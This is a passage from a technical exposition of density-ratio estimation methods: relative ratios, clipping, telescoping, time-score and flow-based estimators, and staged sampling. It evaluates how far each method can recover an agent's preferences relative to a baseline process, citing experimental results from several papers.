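Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, used motion-sensor recordings to train a classifier to tell walking from cycling for a new user. They had labelled recordings only from 20 earlier users. A common remedy is to weight those recordings, as in importance sampling, by the new user's density divided by the earlier users'. The classifier averaged 88.0% accuracy without weights but 85.4% when weighted by the estimated ratio, a drop that Yamada and colleagues attribute to the instability of the estimate. Weighted by their bounded substitute, it averaged 89.2%. The substitute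 also did best at telling walking from running and from riding a train, though it beat the next best method by less than one percentage point.

### The relative density ratio

The relative density ratio divides the agent's density by a mixture of the agent's density and the baseline's:

r_α = π / (απ + (1 − α)b)

Here α is the agent's share of the mixture, with 0 ≤ α < 1. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary ratio. For any larger α, (1 − α)b cannot be negative, so the denominator is at least απ and r_α is at most 1/α. The ratio equals 1/α on transitions that the agent makes and the baseline never does, so it is defined even there.

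Dividing the top and bottom by b shows that r_α depends only on the ordinary ratio r = π/b:

r_α = r / (αr + 1 − α)

With α = 0.1, an ordinary ratio of 1 stays at 1, a ratio of 9 becomes 5, and the running example's 9,000 becomes 9.990. Ratios far below the cap of 10 change little, and ratios far above it all end up just under 10.

The cap also removes the instability that makes importance sampling fail. Because r_α times the mixture density is π, the average square of r_α under the mixture equals the average of r_α under the agent, which cannot exceed 1/α. In the running example, the average square is 9.0, compared with 8,100 for the ordinary ratio under the baseline. Estimating the average weight to within 10% therefore takes about 800 samples from the mixture, compared with 810,000 from the baseline.

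### Fitting it by least squares

Yamada and colleagues estimate r_α with a method they call RuLSIF, for relative unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. It looks for the function g that is closest to r_α, measured by the average squared difference over the mixture:

J(g) = ½ E_mix[ (g − r_α)² ]

The observer doesn't know r_α, but expanding the square makes this harmless. In the cross term, r_α is multiplied by the mixture density, and the product is π. The term in r_α² does not depend on g. What remains is

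J(g) = (α/2) E_π[g²] + ((1 − α)/2) E_b[g²] − E_π[g] + constant

and the observer can estimate every average in it from samples of the agent and the baseline.

For g, Yamada and colleagues use a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each of the agent's samples. J is then quadratic in the weights θ, so the best weights solve a system of linear equations:

θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

Each entry of h is the average height of one bump over the agent's samples. Each entry of H is the average product of two bumps, with the agent's samples contributing a share α and the baseline's a share 1 − α. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Cross-validation, which checks the fit on held-out samples, picks λ and the width of the bumps.

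The running example has only two outcomes, so g consists of one number for each. Without the penalty, the estimate for the goal comes from replacing the probabilities in the formula for r_α with observed frequencies. At α = 0.1, the estimate is 10 if the goal never appears in 1,000 baseline transitions, which happens nine times in ten, and 9.90 if it appears once. The true value is 9.990, so both estimates are within 1% of it.

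The term (α/2) E_π[g²] causes this by penalising large values of g on the agent's own samples, which are plentiful where the baseline's are missing. At α = 0 the term disappears, and if a baseline batch doesn't include the goal, only the λ penalty limits g there. The estimate is then 0.9/λ, which depends on the observer's choice of λ and not on the baseline.

Kumagai, Iwata and Fujiwara (2021), in *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation*, add that a few extremely large values can dominate the fit when estimating an ordinary ratio. They consider this particularly serious for neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit those values. Their method sets α to 0.5 and keeps the closed-form solution, but applies it to features that a network has learned from related datasets, so it needs only a few samples from each new distribution.

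### What theory and small experiments support

*Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation*, by Liu, Yamada and colleagues (2012), uses RuLSIF to find abrupt changes in sensor, speech and Twitter data by comparing neighbouring stretches of a record. They explain that how fast the least-squares estimate of the ordinary ratio converges depends on that ratio's largest value. If that value is infinite, the usual guarantee no longer holds.

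For the relative ratio, Yamada and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error of the fitted function, averaged over the mixture, is at most of order

√λ × max{1, R(r_α)}

R loosely measures how large and rough a function is. The penalty λ must shrink as the number of samples n grows, but more slowly than n^(−2/(2+γ)), where γ lies between 0 and 2 and is larger for richer families of functions. For a simple family, the error can therefore shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

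The theorem assumes that the family contains the true relative ratio. The cap helps because R is at least the function's largest value, but R can still be large if the relative ratio drops from 10 to nearly 0 over a short distance. Yamada and colleagues also prove that, for large samples, the variance of one estimate of the overall divergence between the distributions does not depend on the complexity of a correctly chosen model. They warn that this protection against overfitting does not extend to the ratio itself.

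Their toy experiments used 300 samples from each of two distributions and compared α = 0, 0.5 and 0.95. The numerator was always a standard Gaussian. The denominator was the same Gaussian, a narrower one, a wider one, one shifted by half a standard deviation, or a mixture with 5% of its samples centred three standard deviations away. The ordinary ratio is unbounded for the narrower and the shifted denominators, because the denominator's tail thins faster than the numerator's. The estimates generally improved as α rose.

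A large α makes the relative ratio nearly flat. At α = 0.95, it cannot exceed about 1.05. When Yamada and colleagues used the estimates to test whether two distributions differed, this setting often failed to tell them apart, and α = 0.5 did best for the shifted Gaussian. When they looked for outliers, the best setting also depended on dimension. On their accuracy score, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1, α = 0 scored 0.933 in one dimension and α = 0.95 scored 0.896. In ten dimensions, α = 0.95 did better, scoring 0.859 against 0.842 for α = 0.

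These experiments provide little evidence about capable agents, because the distributions in the 300-sample tests were close together. Even the shifted pair, which is the furthest apart, has a KL divergence of only 0.125 nats, compared with 8.0 in the running example. The ordinary ratio is infinite only in the far tails, where samples rarely fall, whereas a capable agent's ratios are large at the transitions it makes most often.

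### Classifiers already estimate a bounded quantity

A classifier trained on a share α of agent samples and a share 1 − α of baseline samples estimates

Pr(agent | x) = απ / (απ + (1 − α)b) = α r_α

With equal numbers of samples, the classifier's output is half the relative ratio at α = ½. In the running example, the ideal output for the goal is 0.99989 and the relative ratio is 1.99978. The classifiers in Uchibe's method therefore already estimate a bounded quantity. Converting their outputs to log-odds removes the protection of that bound, because it maps the interval between 0.9999 and 1 to values from 9.2 nats to infinity.

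*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) uses the relative ratio at α = ½ without that conversion to judge programs that generate images or scientific data. Real data is in the numerator, so a value near 0 means the generator produces that sample far too often, and a value near 2 means it almost never does.

They tested this on pairs of one-dimensional Gaussians placed increasingly far apart. They trained one small neural network to estimate the ordinary ratio and another of the same design to estimate the relative ratio, using 1,000 draws from each Gaussian. They summarised each result by a squared Hellinger distance, which measures separation and is 0 for identical distributions. Its upper limit is 1 between the two Gaussians and 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, between one Gaussian and the even mixture of both.

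When the means were 8 apart, the samples hardly overlapped, so both distances should have been at their maximum, which is 1 for the ordinary ratio and 0.293 for the relative ratio. The estimate from the ordinary ratio was far from 1 because the network extrapolated badly into regions with little data. The estimate from the relative ratio was almost exactly 0.293.

Estimates of the relative ratio had errors too. In one test, the estimate was far off beyond x = 3, where there were few samples. Estimates near the cap also depended on the function the network used to keep its output between 0 and 2, and one seemingly common choice made them too low.

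An observer also cannot tell from an estimate of 0.293 how far apart the distributions are. Two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 are 32 nats apart when their means differ by 8, and 72 nats apart when their means differ by 12. The bounded distance is 0.293 in both cases.

The exact size of an extreme ratio may not matter for judging a generator. Xu and colleagues compared real photographs of celebrities with 160,000 faces from a diffusion model, and 159,719 of the generated faces had a lower relative ratio than any real one. They scored the same images the network had trained on, which can exaggerate the separation. The model clearly has a bias that needs correcting, whether a typical generated face is a hundred or ten thousand times too common. The exact size may not matter for finding abrupt changes in a time series either. Researchers have since used relative ratios in language-model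 training too.

### Clipping an estimate

In clipping, also called truncation, the observer instead estimates the ordinary ratio and then replaces every value above some cap with the cap, or caps the log-ratio in the same way. This lowers the variance of anything computed from the ratios, but introduces a bias because it makes the largest values too small.

The running example shows how the two trade off. Suppose a statistician who knows the true ratios draws 1,000 baseline samples and averages their weights, for which the correct answer is 1.

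| Cap on the weights | Average in the long run | Standard error with 1,000 samples | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 |

A cap of 1,000 cuts the typical error by more than two-thirds. But a cap of 0.1, which gives every transition the same weight and so ignores the goal, does nearly as well, so most of the improvement comes from discarding the one transition that matters. The cap also has to rise as data accumulate. With a million samples, the error without a cap is 0.09, while a cap of 1,000 still leaves a bias of 0.8.

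Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon used clipping to estimate KL divergences in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2020). They started from the average log-ratio over agent samples, minus the logarithm of the average ratio over baseline samples. The second average should be 1, but it is very noisy for the reasons given earlier. They therefore clipped the ratio in that average to lie between exp(−τ) and exp(τ), for a chosen τ. The clipped ratio has a variance of at most (exp(τ) − exp(−τ))²/4, so τ controls the noise.

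The bias can push this estimate above the true value. With the correct ratios, unlimited data and an upper limit of 1,000, the second average in the running example is 0.2 instead of 1. Its logarithm is −1.6, so the estimated KL divergence is 9.6 nats instead of 8.0.

Truncation has stronger theoretical support in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one way of behaving to estimate the long-run reward of another. Chen and colleagues report a result by Mehrabi and Wager on an estimator that combines truncated weights with a model of the rewards. The estimator converges at the standard rate if the average square of the ratio is finite, even though the ratio is unbounded. Otherwise it converges more slowly, and no method can do better if the only assumption is that the past's influence on the process gradually fades.

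That result concerns an average reward, which can stay accurate despite errors in a few very large ratios if those ratios contribute little to the total. An inferred objective, however, depends on each ratio separately. Capping the log-ratio in the running example at ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, lowers the inferred value gap from 11.4 to 9.2. The gap would also be 9.2 for any rarer goal, including one that the baseline can never reach. Chen and colleagues make the general point that truncation can stabilize estimates when support is missing but cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

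Unlike the relative ratio, clipping has the advantage of leaving everything below the cap unchanged. But it starts from an estimate of the ordinary ratio and keeps that estimate's errors below the cap. Yamada and colleagues make this objection to a similar method, which flattens the estimated ratio by raising it to a power below 1, because a poor estimate is still poor after this change. RuLSIF doesn't need to estimate the ordinary ratio.

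### Converting back to the ordinary ratio

The identity that links transitions to the objective calls for the log-ratio. An observer who put the logarithm of the relative ratio there instead would get nearly the same answer for very different baselines:

| Baseline probability of the goal | Ordinary ratio | Value gap from the ordinary ratio (nats) | Relative ratio at α = 0.1 | Value gap from the relative ratio (nats) |
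|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9,000 | 11.4 | 9.990 | 4.5 |
| 0.000001 | 900,000 | 16.0 | 9.9999 | 4.5 |
| 0 | Undefined | No finite value | 10 | 4.5 |

The log-ratios for the goal in the first two rows differ by 4.6 nats, but the relative ratios differ by only a tenth of one percent. The relative ratio still depends on how reliably the agent succeeds. If the agent reached the goal only half the time, the last column in the first row would be 2.9. The cap removes nearly all the evidence from the goal's rarity under the baseline. That evidence made up about four fifths of the inferred gap.

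In principle the observer can recover it, because the formula for r_α in terms of r has an exact inverse:

r = (1 − α) r_α / (1 − α r_α)

As r_α approaches 1/α, the denominator approaches zero and small errors become large ones. For small errors, a given percentage error in r_α grows by a factor of 1 + αr/(1 − α). In the running example the factor is 1,001, so an error of 0.01% in the relative ratio becomes an error of about 10% in the ordinary ratio. Larger errors have more drastic effects:

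| Estimated relative ratio (α = 0.1) | Recovered ordinary ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.90 | 891 | 6.8 |
| 9.98 | 4,491 | 8.4 |
| 9.990 (correct) | About 9,000 | 9.1 |
| 9.999 | 89,991 | 11.4 |
| 10 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 10.01 | −9,009 | Undefined |

Nothing in the RuLSIF formula keeps the estimate below 1/α, so inverting it can give a negative ratio. The convergence theorem provides little assurance against this because it bounds the average error over the mixture, while the inversion needs an estimate accurate to a few parts in 100,000 at one particular transition.

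With 1,000 baseline samples, inverting the relative ratio gives the same estimates as dividing the two frequencies directly, so the benefit of the bound is lost. A batch without the goal gave a relative ratio of 10, which converts to an infinite ratio. A batch with one goal gave 9.90 (9.901 to three decimal places), which converts to 900.

A smaller α raises the cap and preserves more of the ratio. One natural choice is α = 1/N, where N is the number of baseline samples. The denominator is then the mixture from the earlier argument about limits, which N samples often cannot distinguish from the baseline. With N = 1,000, the cap is 1,000, or 6.9 nats on a log scale. The true relative ratio for the goal is about 900 if its baseline probability is 0.0001 and 999 if it is 0.000001. But the estimate is 1,000 if the goal is absent from the baseline record and 474 if it appears once, so the data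 still do not distinguish between the two baseline probabilities.

### Whether the ordering survives

A bounded ratio can still be useful because an observer often needs only to rank transitions. The relative ratio increases with the ordinary ratio, so it ranks transitions in the same order for any α. In the linearly solvable model, among the destinations reachable from one state, the agent most values the one with the highest ratio.

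Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result, that if two distributions have the same support, replacing each sample by its exact relative ratio preserves the KL divergence between them and every other divergence in the same family. The theorem holds because the relative and ordinary ratios determine each other. It therefore requires exact values, which an observer lacks near the cap.

An ordering would also not show how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. It would not be enough to separate a state's reward from its value either, because that requires adding and subtracting log-ratios from several transitions.

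Near the cap, finite data are often not enough to recover even the ordering. Suppose the agent in state x goes to goal A 45% of the time and to goal B 45% of the time, while the baseline reaches A once in 10,000 tries and B once in a million. The agent then values B above A by 4.6 nats, scaled by βγ as before. At α = 0.1, the true relative ratios are in the right order, at 9.980 for A and 9.9998 for B. But nine times in ten, a record of 1,000 baseline transitions contains neither goal, and the unpenalized least-squares estimate is then exactly 10 for both.

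A method that smooths across neighbouring states might still give A and B different values, but their order would depend on the width of the bumps, the penalty or the network's output function. The observer needs about 30,000 baseline transitions to have a 95% chance of seeing A at least once. When A has appeared and B has not, the ordinary ratio also ranks them correctly.

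## Estimating the full ratio in small steps

Capping a ratio discards the size of its largest values. Some statisticians instead try to recover the full ratio by dividing the gap between the two distributions into smaller gaps, estimating a ratio across each one and multiplying the results. Rhodes and colleagues introduced this method, telescoping density-ratio estimation, to address the density chasm.

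The method rests on an identity. Let p₀ be the agent's distribution, p_m the baseline's, and p₁ to p_(m−1) a chain of distributions in between. Then

p₀(x)/p_m(x) = p₀(x)/p₁(x) × p₁(x)/p₂(x) × … × p_(m−1)(x)/p_m(x)

Each intermediate density appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The identity is exact for any chain whose densities are all positive at x. In the running example, four ratios of about 10 multiply to give the full ratio of 9,000.

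Neighbouring distributions in a chain overlap, so a classifier with the wrong ratio between them also misclassifies many samples, which raises its loss. A wrong ratio hardly raises the loss when the two distributions are separated by a density chasm.

### Making the chain and fitting it

The observer has samples only from the two ends of the chain and has to make the rest. For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues pair each agent sample x₀ at random with a baseline sample x_m and take a weighted combination:

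x_k = √(1 − α_k²) x₀ + α_k x_m

The weight α_k rises from 0 at the agent's end to 1 at the baseline's. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so if both ends have the same variance, every intermediate distribution has that variance too. A classifier then can't tell neighbouring distributions apart by their spread alone.

For discrete data such as letters, where weighted combinations make no sense, Rhodes and colleagues cut each sample into m blocks. The k-th intermediate sample combines the first k blocks of the baseline sample with the remaining blocks of the agent sample. In some of their tests, each sample is a pair, and they mix one half while holding the other fixed. An observer who has baseline transitions from the states the agent visits could likewise keep the starting state fixed and mix only the next state.

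Each neighbouring pair then has its own classifier, trained to separate the pair with the same logistic loss as before. The classifiers share most of the network, but each has its own scaling factors and output layer. To estimate the log ratio at a point x, the observer adds up all the classifiers' log-odds at x.

The number of steps and their spacing are chosen by trial and error. If one classifier's loss falls towards zero during training, the two distributions it is trained to tell apart are still too far from each other, and the chain needs more steps or different spacing. Using too many steps seems to do little harm. On images of handwritten digits, going from 5 steps to 30 changed the score by no more than 0.03 bits per dimension.

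### What the first tests showed

Rhodes and colleagues applied a chain of four steps to their test with two Gaussians, one a million times narrower than the other. With 100 samples from each, telescoping gave a better estimate than a single classifier did with 100,000.

This test was very favourable. As before, the model had the right form and Rhodes and colleagues supplied the height of every parabola, so each classifier had to learn only its steepness. The supplied heights add up to 13.8 nats and the KL divergence is 13.3, so an observer could get close to the answer from the heights alone.

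The steepness depends almost entirely on the width of the narrow Gaussian. With the most uneven spacing that Rhodes and colleagues tried, the first intermediate distribution is about 15 times as wide as the narrow one, and the first step alone accounts for more than 99% of the total steepness. If both distributions are known to be Gaussian, the variance of 100 narrow samples is enough to estimate the steepness to within about 14%. The comparison is fair because the single classifier had the same samples and the same knowledge of the form, and still failed. It shows that a chain can use information that a single classifier fails to use, in a case where the samples and the known form are together enough to estimate the steepness.

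Rhodes and colleagues ran a harder test in up to 320 dimensions, using the correlated Gaussian variables on which a single classifier had failed above 20 nats. The variables come in pairs, and the task is to estimate their mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the correlated variables and independent variables with the same individual distributions. The true value in 320 dimensions is about 80 nats, and telescoping estimated it accurately from 100,000 samples. They did not supply the heights this time, but the classifiers again had the correct form, a quadratic function of the variables.

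Their third test, which had no such formula, used pairs of grids of handwritten characters. Each character in the second grid is the one that follows, in its alphabet, the character at the same position in the first. With nine characters per grid, the mutual information is about 35 nats, and only telescoping estimated it accurately. On the images of digits, where the single-classifier estimate had added almost nothing to a fitted Gaussian, telescoping improved the score from 2.01 bits per dimension to between 1.35 and 1.39, a gain of roughly 360 nats per image. When the starting distribution was a neural model that already resembled the digits, telescoping improved the score very little, and a single classifier did about as well.

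### Trained in one place, used in another

The method evaluates every classifier in the chain at the same point x, but trains each one on samples from only two neighbouring distributions. To estimate the ratio at one of the agent's transitions, an observer has to use the last classifier in a region where it may have had no training samples. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch but did not find it to be a problem in their experiments. They guessed that sharing most of the network between classifiers helps, and said they lacked a theoretical explanation of why the method needs so few samples.

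*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann co-wrote, treats the mismatch as a serious flaw. One experiment placed three intermediate distributions between a Gaussian centred on −1 with a width of 0.1 and another centred on 1 with a width of 0.2. All four classifiers were accurate on samples from the distributions they had been trained on. On samples from the two Gaussians, several were clearly wrong, and so was the product of all four.

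Their alternative trains a single classifier to recognise all the distributions at once. The classes are the agent, the baseline and K auxiliary distributions, and the classifier computes a score h for each class at every point. With equal numbers of samples per class, the probability of a class is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The sum is the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison:

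ln[ π(x)/b(x) ] = h_agent(x) − h_baseline(x)

Srivastava and colleagues call this a multinomial estimator. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the equation holds wherever any of the distributions has positive density. The auxiliary distributions must overlap with both distributions in the ratio, but they don't need to form a chain. In one dimension, a single Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, was enough.

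| Test | True KL divergence (nats) | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, means 3 apart | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| One dimension, means 4 apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, equal means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

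Telescoping works fairly well when the two distributions have the same mean, as in the original tests, and poorly when their means differ. A capable agent usually resembles the second case, because it goes to different places from the baseline. Srivastava and colleagues write that their method beats all the others when the means are equal, but in 320 dimensions telescoping came slightly closer to the true value. Their method can also overestimate the true value, as it did by 20 nats in one of the 40-dimensional tests, and they give no bound on its error.

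These tests again used quadratic functions, which is the correct form for the log-ratio of two Gaussians. Srivastava and colleagues therefore kept the quadratic functions but repeated some of the tests with heavier-tailed distributions, a mixture of two Gaussians, and distributions cut off at fixed limits. The estimated KL divergence was always within about 10% of the true value, which ranged from about 50 to 110 nats. So the method tolerates a moderately wrong form, at least for simple, smooth distributions.

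Both papers tested what the network had learned from the grids of characters by using it to identify individual characters. Rhodes and colleagues reported more than 97% accuracy for telescoping. Srivastava and colleagues, following the same set-up, got 91% for telescoping with four characters per grid and 85% with nine, compared with about 100% for the multinomial classifier. The papers have three authors in common, so the difference between their telescoping results suggests that the method's results depend on details of the training.

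### From steps to a continuous path

As the number of steps grows, the sum of log-ratios along the chain becomes an integral. Let t run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the agent, and let p_t be the distribution at each point of the way. Then

ln[ π(x)/b(x) ] = ∫₀¹ (∂/∂t) ln p_t(x) dt

The quantity inside the integral is the time score, the rate at which the log-density at a fixed point x changes as the distribution moves from baseline to agent. Kristy Choi and colleagues took this limit in *Density ratio estimation via infinitesimal classification* (2022) and trained one network to estimate the time score for any x and t. The true time score is unknown, so they rearranged the squared error into a loss that does not contain it. This loss includes the derivative of the network's output with respect to t, and computing that derivative makes every training step slow.

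*Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) proposes a target that takes less computation. In its main set-up, the path runs from Gaussian noise to the data. At each point along the path, the noisy versions of a single data point have a Gaussian distribution, whose time score has a simple formula. The time score of the whole path at x is the average of these individual scores over all the data points that could have produced x. A network trained by least squares to predict the individual scores converges on their average, so it learns the time score of the whole path without needing it as a training target.

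Yu and colleagues tested this on pairs of Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every dimension, so each added dimension puts them 8 nats further apart. Their method was more accurate than the earlier one after the same number of training steps, and each step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15. In the 320-dimensional test of mutual information, both methods eventually reached accurate values, but a version of their method that learns one component of the time score per dimension reached them much sooner. On handwritten digits, that version scored 1.26 bits per dimension at 58 milliseconds per step, and the earlier method scored 1.30 at 347 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues could not train the simpler version of their method on the digits.

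They warn that such scores can be off by an unknown constant, because a density built from an estimated ratio need not add up to 1. When they tried to estimate this constant with a standard sampling method, the answers ranged from −1,100 to 650, depending on the step size. The warning applies equally to the digit scores for telescoping.

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Let K be the number of points at which the observer evaluates the time score s along the path, let ŝ be the network's estimate, and let L(x) limit how fast the true time score at x changes with t. If p̂ is the density that results from integrating ŝ, then

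KL(π‖p̂)² ≤ E[L(x)²]/(2K²) + 2E[(s − ŝ)²]

The first term shrinks as K grows, so the error from approximating the integral is easy to control. The second term is the network's squared error, averaged over the agent's samples for every t. But training reduces the error on samples from p_t, which near t = 0 come from the other end of the path, so the mismatch found in telescoping remains. Yu and colleagues show that the second term falls in proportion to 1/N with N samples, but they assume the model contains the true time score, and such a model can be accurate even in regions where it has no data.

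### Bridges and flows

The path from noise to data works well for modeling images, but an observer of an agent has two sets of samples and no formula for either distribution. For such cases, researchers use a bridge. They draw one sample from each set, take a point partway between the two, and add noise that is largest in the middle of the path and disappears at the ends.

The noise gives every intermediate distribution some density everywhere, even if the agent and the baseline share no transitions, but it cannot create a ratio that does not exist. Suppose the baseline can get no closer than one unit to the goal. Near the baseline's end of the path, the density at the goal comes only from the added noise, and noise of width w contributes about 1/(2w²) nats to the log-ratio. That is 50 nats at a width of 0.1 and 200 nats at a width of 0.05, and it grows without limit as the width goes to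 zero. Stopping the integral just short of the end gives a finite number, but that number depends on the stopping point. Chen and colleagues describe smoothing as keeping something like a ratio everywhere while losing the original quantity.

*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that uses a flow instead of a path between the two distributions. A flow is a network that gradually turns Gaussian noise into data by moving each point along a velocity field. This network takes a label as input, so it can produce samples from either distribution. Applied to an agent, it would have one velocity field, u_π, for the agent's transitions and another, u_b, for the baseline's.

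Both fields start from the same noise, where the log-ratio is zero. The observer takes a transition, runs it backwards to noise under the agent's field, and adds up the changes in the log-ratio on the way:

(d/dt) ln r_t = ∇·(u_b − u_π) + (u_b − u_π)·∇ ln p_b,t

Here p_b,t is the distribution the baseline's field has produced by time t. The first term measures how differently the two fields spread nearby points apart. The second measures how the baseline's density changes along the difference between the two fields.

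Antipov and colleagues compared the flow method with a classifier and with both time-score methods on the correlated Gaussians, using 100,000 samples from each distribution. In 320 dimensions, where the true value is about 80 nats, the classifier was off by 27 nats on average, Choi and colleagues' method by 3.6 and Yu and colleagues' method by 2.2. The flow method was off by 1.2 nats when the training paths contained extra noise, but by 21 nats in two versions without it.

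Antipov and colleagues are mainly interested in biology, where they ask whether a cell is more typical of treated or untreated tissue. Treated and untreated cells often look alike. The equation assumes that the two distributions have the same support throughout, and Antipov and colleagues say that their method can become numerically unstable when the distributions overlap little or not at all, particularly in high dimensions. They propose ways to detect such failures, but a finite, stable answer would not rule out missing support. A smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives every point some density, so the estimated ratio is finite even for a transition that the baseline never makes.

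### Where the gain comes from

None of these methods collects any new baseline data. The running example makes it easy to see what follows from that. Its two outcomes, the goal and elsewhere, have nothing halfway between them, so the only natural intermediates are mixtures of the agent's samples and the baseline's:

| Distribution | Agent's share | Probability of the goal | Ratio to the next row |
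|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| First mixture | 0.1 | 0.090 | 9.9 |
| Second mixture | 0.01 | 0.0091 | 9.1 |
| Third mixture | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 10.0 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0.0001 | |

All four ratios are modest, and the first three are easy to estimate because the observer can make as many mixed samples as the number of agent samples allows. Estimating the last one still requires the baseline probability of the goal, and 1,000 baseline transitions are usually too few to estimate that.

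Extra mixing would not help if the classifiers have one free number per outcome and no penalty. Each fitted ratio is then one observed frequency divided by the next. When the observer multiplies the ratios, the intermediate frequencies cancel, just as the densities do in the identity. The product is the agent's observed frequency divided by the baseline's, the same estimate as without the chain. The multinomial classifier gives the same result because the auxiliary samples drop out of h_agent − h_baseline.

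So small steps add no information when the baseline record does not contain the goal and nothing links the goal to other states. When the method succeeds, it must be because the classifier's form links states to one another. In the 320-dimensional test, an observer relying on 100,000 baseline samples alone could not certify a KL divergence above ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, by the argument about undetectable mixtures. The estimate of 80 nats therefore depends on the assumption that the log-ratio is quadratic, which was true in this test.

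An assumption of this kind can let the observer estimate the ratio even where the baseline has no samples. Suppose an uncontrolled system moves by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent moves it by about 6. A thousand baseline samples will almost certainly include no move that large. But if the observer knows that both distributions are Gaussian, it can estimate the baseline's mean and standard deviation from the samples near 0 and use the Gaussian formula to calculate the density at 6. This gives a log-ratio of about 18 nats at 6, with a typical error of about 0.8 nats.

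The answer is only as accurate as the formula. If the true baseline had the same mean and variance but slightly heavier tails (a rescaled Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), the log-ratio at 6 would be 12.8 nats, and the observer would have overstated the ratio by a factor of about 180. With 1,000 samples, the observer often could not tell these two baselines apart.

The grids of characters have a different kind of link. A mutual information of 35 nats over nine characters is about 3.9 nats per character, which corresponds to an alphabet of about 50 letters. There are far more possible grids than the 50,000 pairs in the training data, so nearly every grid is new to the classifier. But the characters in different places are independent, and each letter appears in each place about 1,000 times. Replacing one character at a time therefore lets each classifier learn one small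 relation from many examples, whereas the chain would not help if each grid were a single symbol with no parts.

This is also why the centres of the distributions mattered in the tests by Srivastava and colleagues. When the centres are equal, samples from the wider distribution surround those from the narrower one and constrain the fitted function on both sides. When the centres differ, the later classifiers have to extrapolate in one direction. The multinomial classifier extrapolates too. In the region of the agent's samples, its training establishes only that a baseline sample is very unlikely. How unlikely depends on the shape of h_baseline, which is determined by the baseline's samples in a different region. This extrapolation worked well in the tests because the shapes were nearly right.

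Whether the ratio can be estimated for an agent therefore depends on what connects its transitions to those of the baseline. In a physical system with known noise, the connection may be strong enough to support an estimate over many nats. A network without such knowledge still extrapolates according to its architecture and training, but an observer has no reason to trust the result. Cutting the ratio into steps can even make the result worse because, as Chen and colleagues point out, every intermediate ratio adds its own error. Twenty steps with independent errors of 0.3 nats each give a total error of about 1.3 nats, or 6 nats if the errors are all in the same direction.

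### Intermediate points that no system visits

The intermediate samples are artificial, and some may be impossible. A point between two pendulum states is usually another possible state, but a next state halfway between the agent's and the baseline's may be unreachable from the starting state. The average of two chess positions is not a chess position, and taking half the squares from each may put two white kings on the board.

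The identity still holds, because it requires only that the intermediate densities be positive at the transition in question. But if many of the last classifier's intermediate samples are impossible, it can separate them from the baseline by recognising impossible states, and the task is again too easy for it to learn the ratio. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a related case in which the intermediate distribution extends beyond the baseline's support. The last ratio is then undefined on part of its training data, and the fitted values there became extremely large. The final estimate was still accurate at samples from the numerator, so this problem does not always ruin the estimate.

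How often it matters for agents is unknown. Rhodes, Srivastava, Yu, Antipov and their colleagues experimented on artificial distributions, images and cells. None of them estimated the ratio between an agent's transitions and a baseline's, or tried to infer a reward from it.

Intermediate points that the system actually visits would add information. Chen and colleagues trace the idea of staging to molecular simulation, where researchers have long needed the probabilities of events too rare to simulate directly. One of their examples, forward flux sampling, sets milestones along the way to a rare event. The researcher runs the system until some runs reach the first milestone, starts many new runs from there, repeats this at each later milestone, and multiplies the success rates of the stages.

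Suppose three milestones divide the path from x to the goal into four stages, and the uncontrolled system completes each stage one time in ten. Then 900 runs per stage are enough to estimate each success rate to within about 10%, and their product, 0.0001, to within about 20% if the errors are independent. This takes 3,600 short runs, whereas estimating the product directly from complete runs starting at x would take about 250,000 runs for the same accuracy. Records of weaker agents could also serve as stages, because those agents make real transitions.

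This method needs fewer runs because it samples the baseline in states that it rarely reaches unaided, so the observer needs a simulator or a way to put the system into a chosen state. The milestones must also lie on a route that the uncontrolled system can take. Chen and colleagues mention crystals that form by an unexpected route, which the staged samples may not cover. If the baseline can't complete one of the stages, 900 runs will show no success there, and the observer will again have only a lower limit on the ratio.

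## Restricting the estimate by penalties and built-in structure

Cutting a ratio into small steps helps only if something connects the agent's transitions to the baseline's. Many statisticians prefer to state that connection as an explicit assumption. They argue that a prior assumption should determine a number when the data contain too few rare events to do so, for example that the number is unlikely to be enormous or that it changes gradually between similar states. An observer can build such assumptions into a ratio estimate by penalising extreme values or by limiting the form of the classifier.

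### Fits with no finite answer

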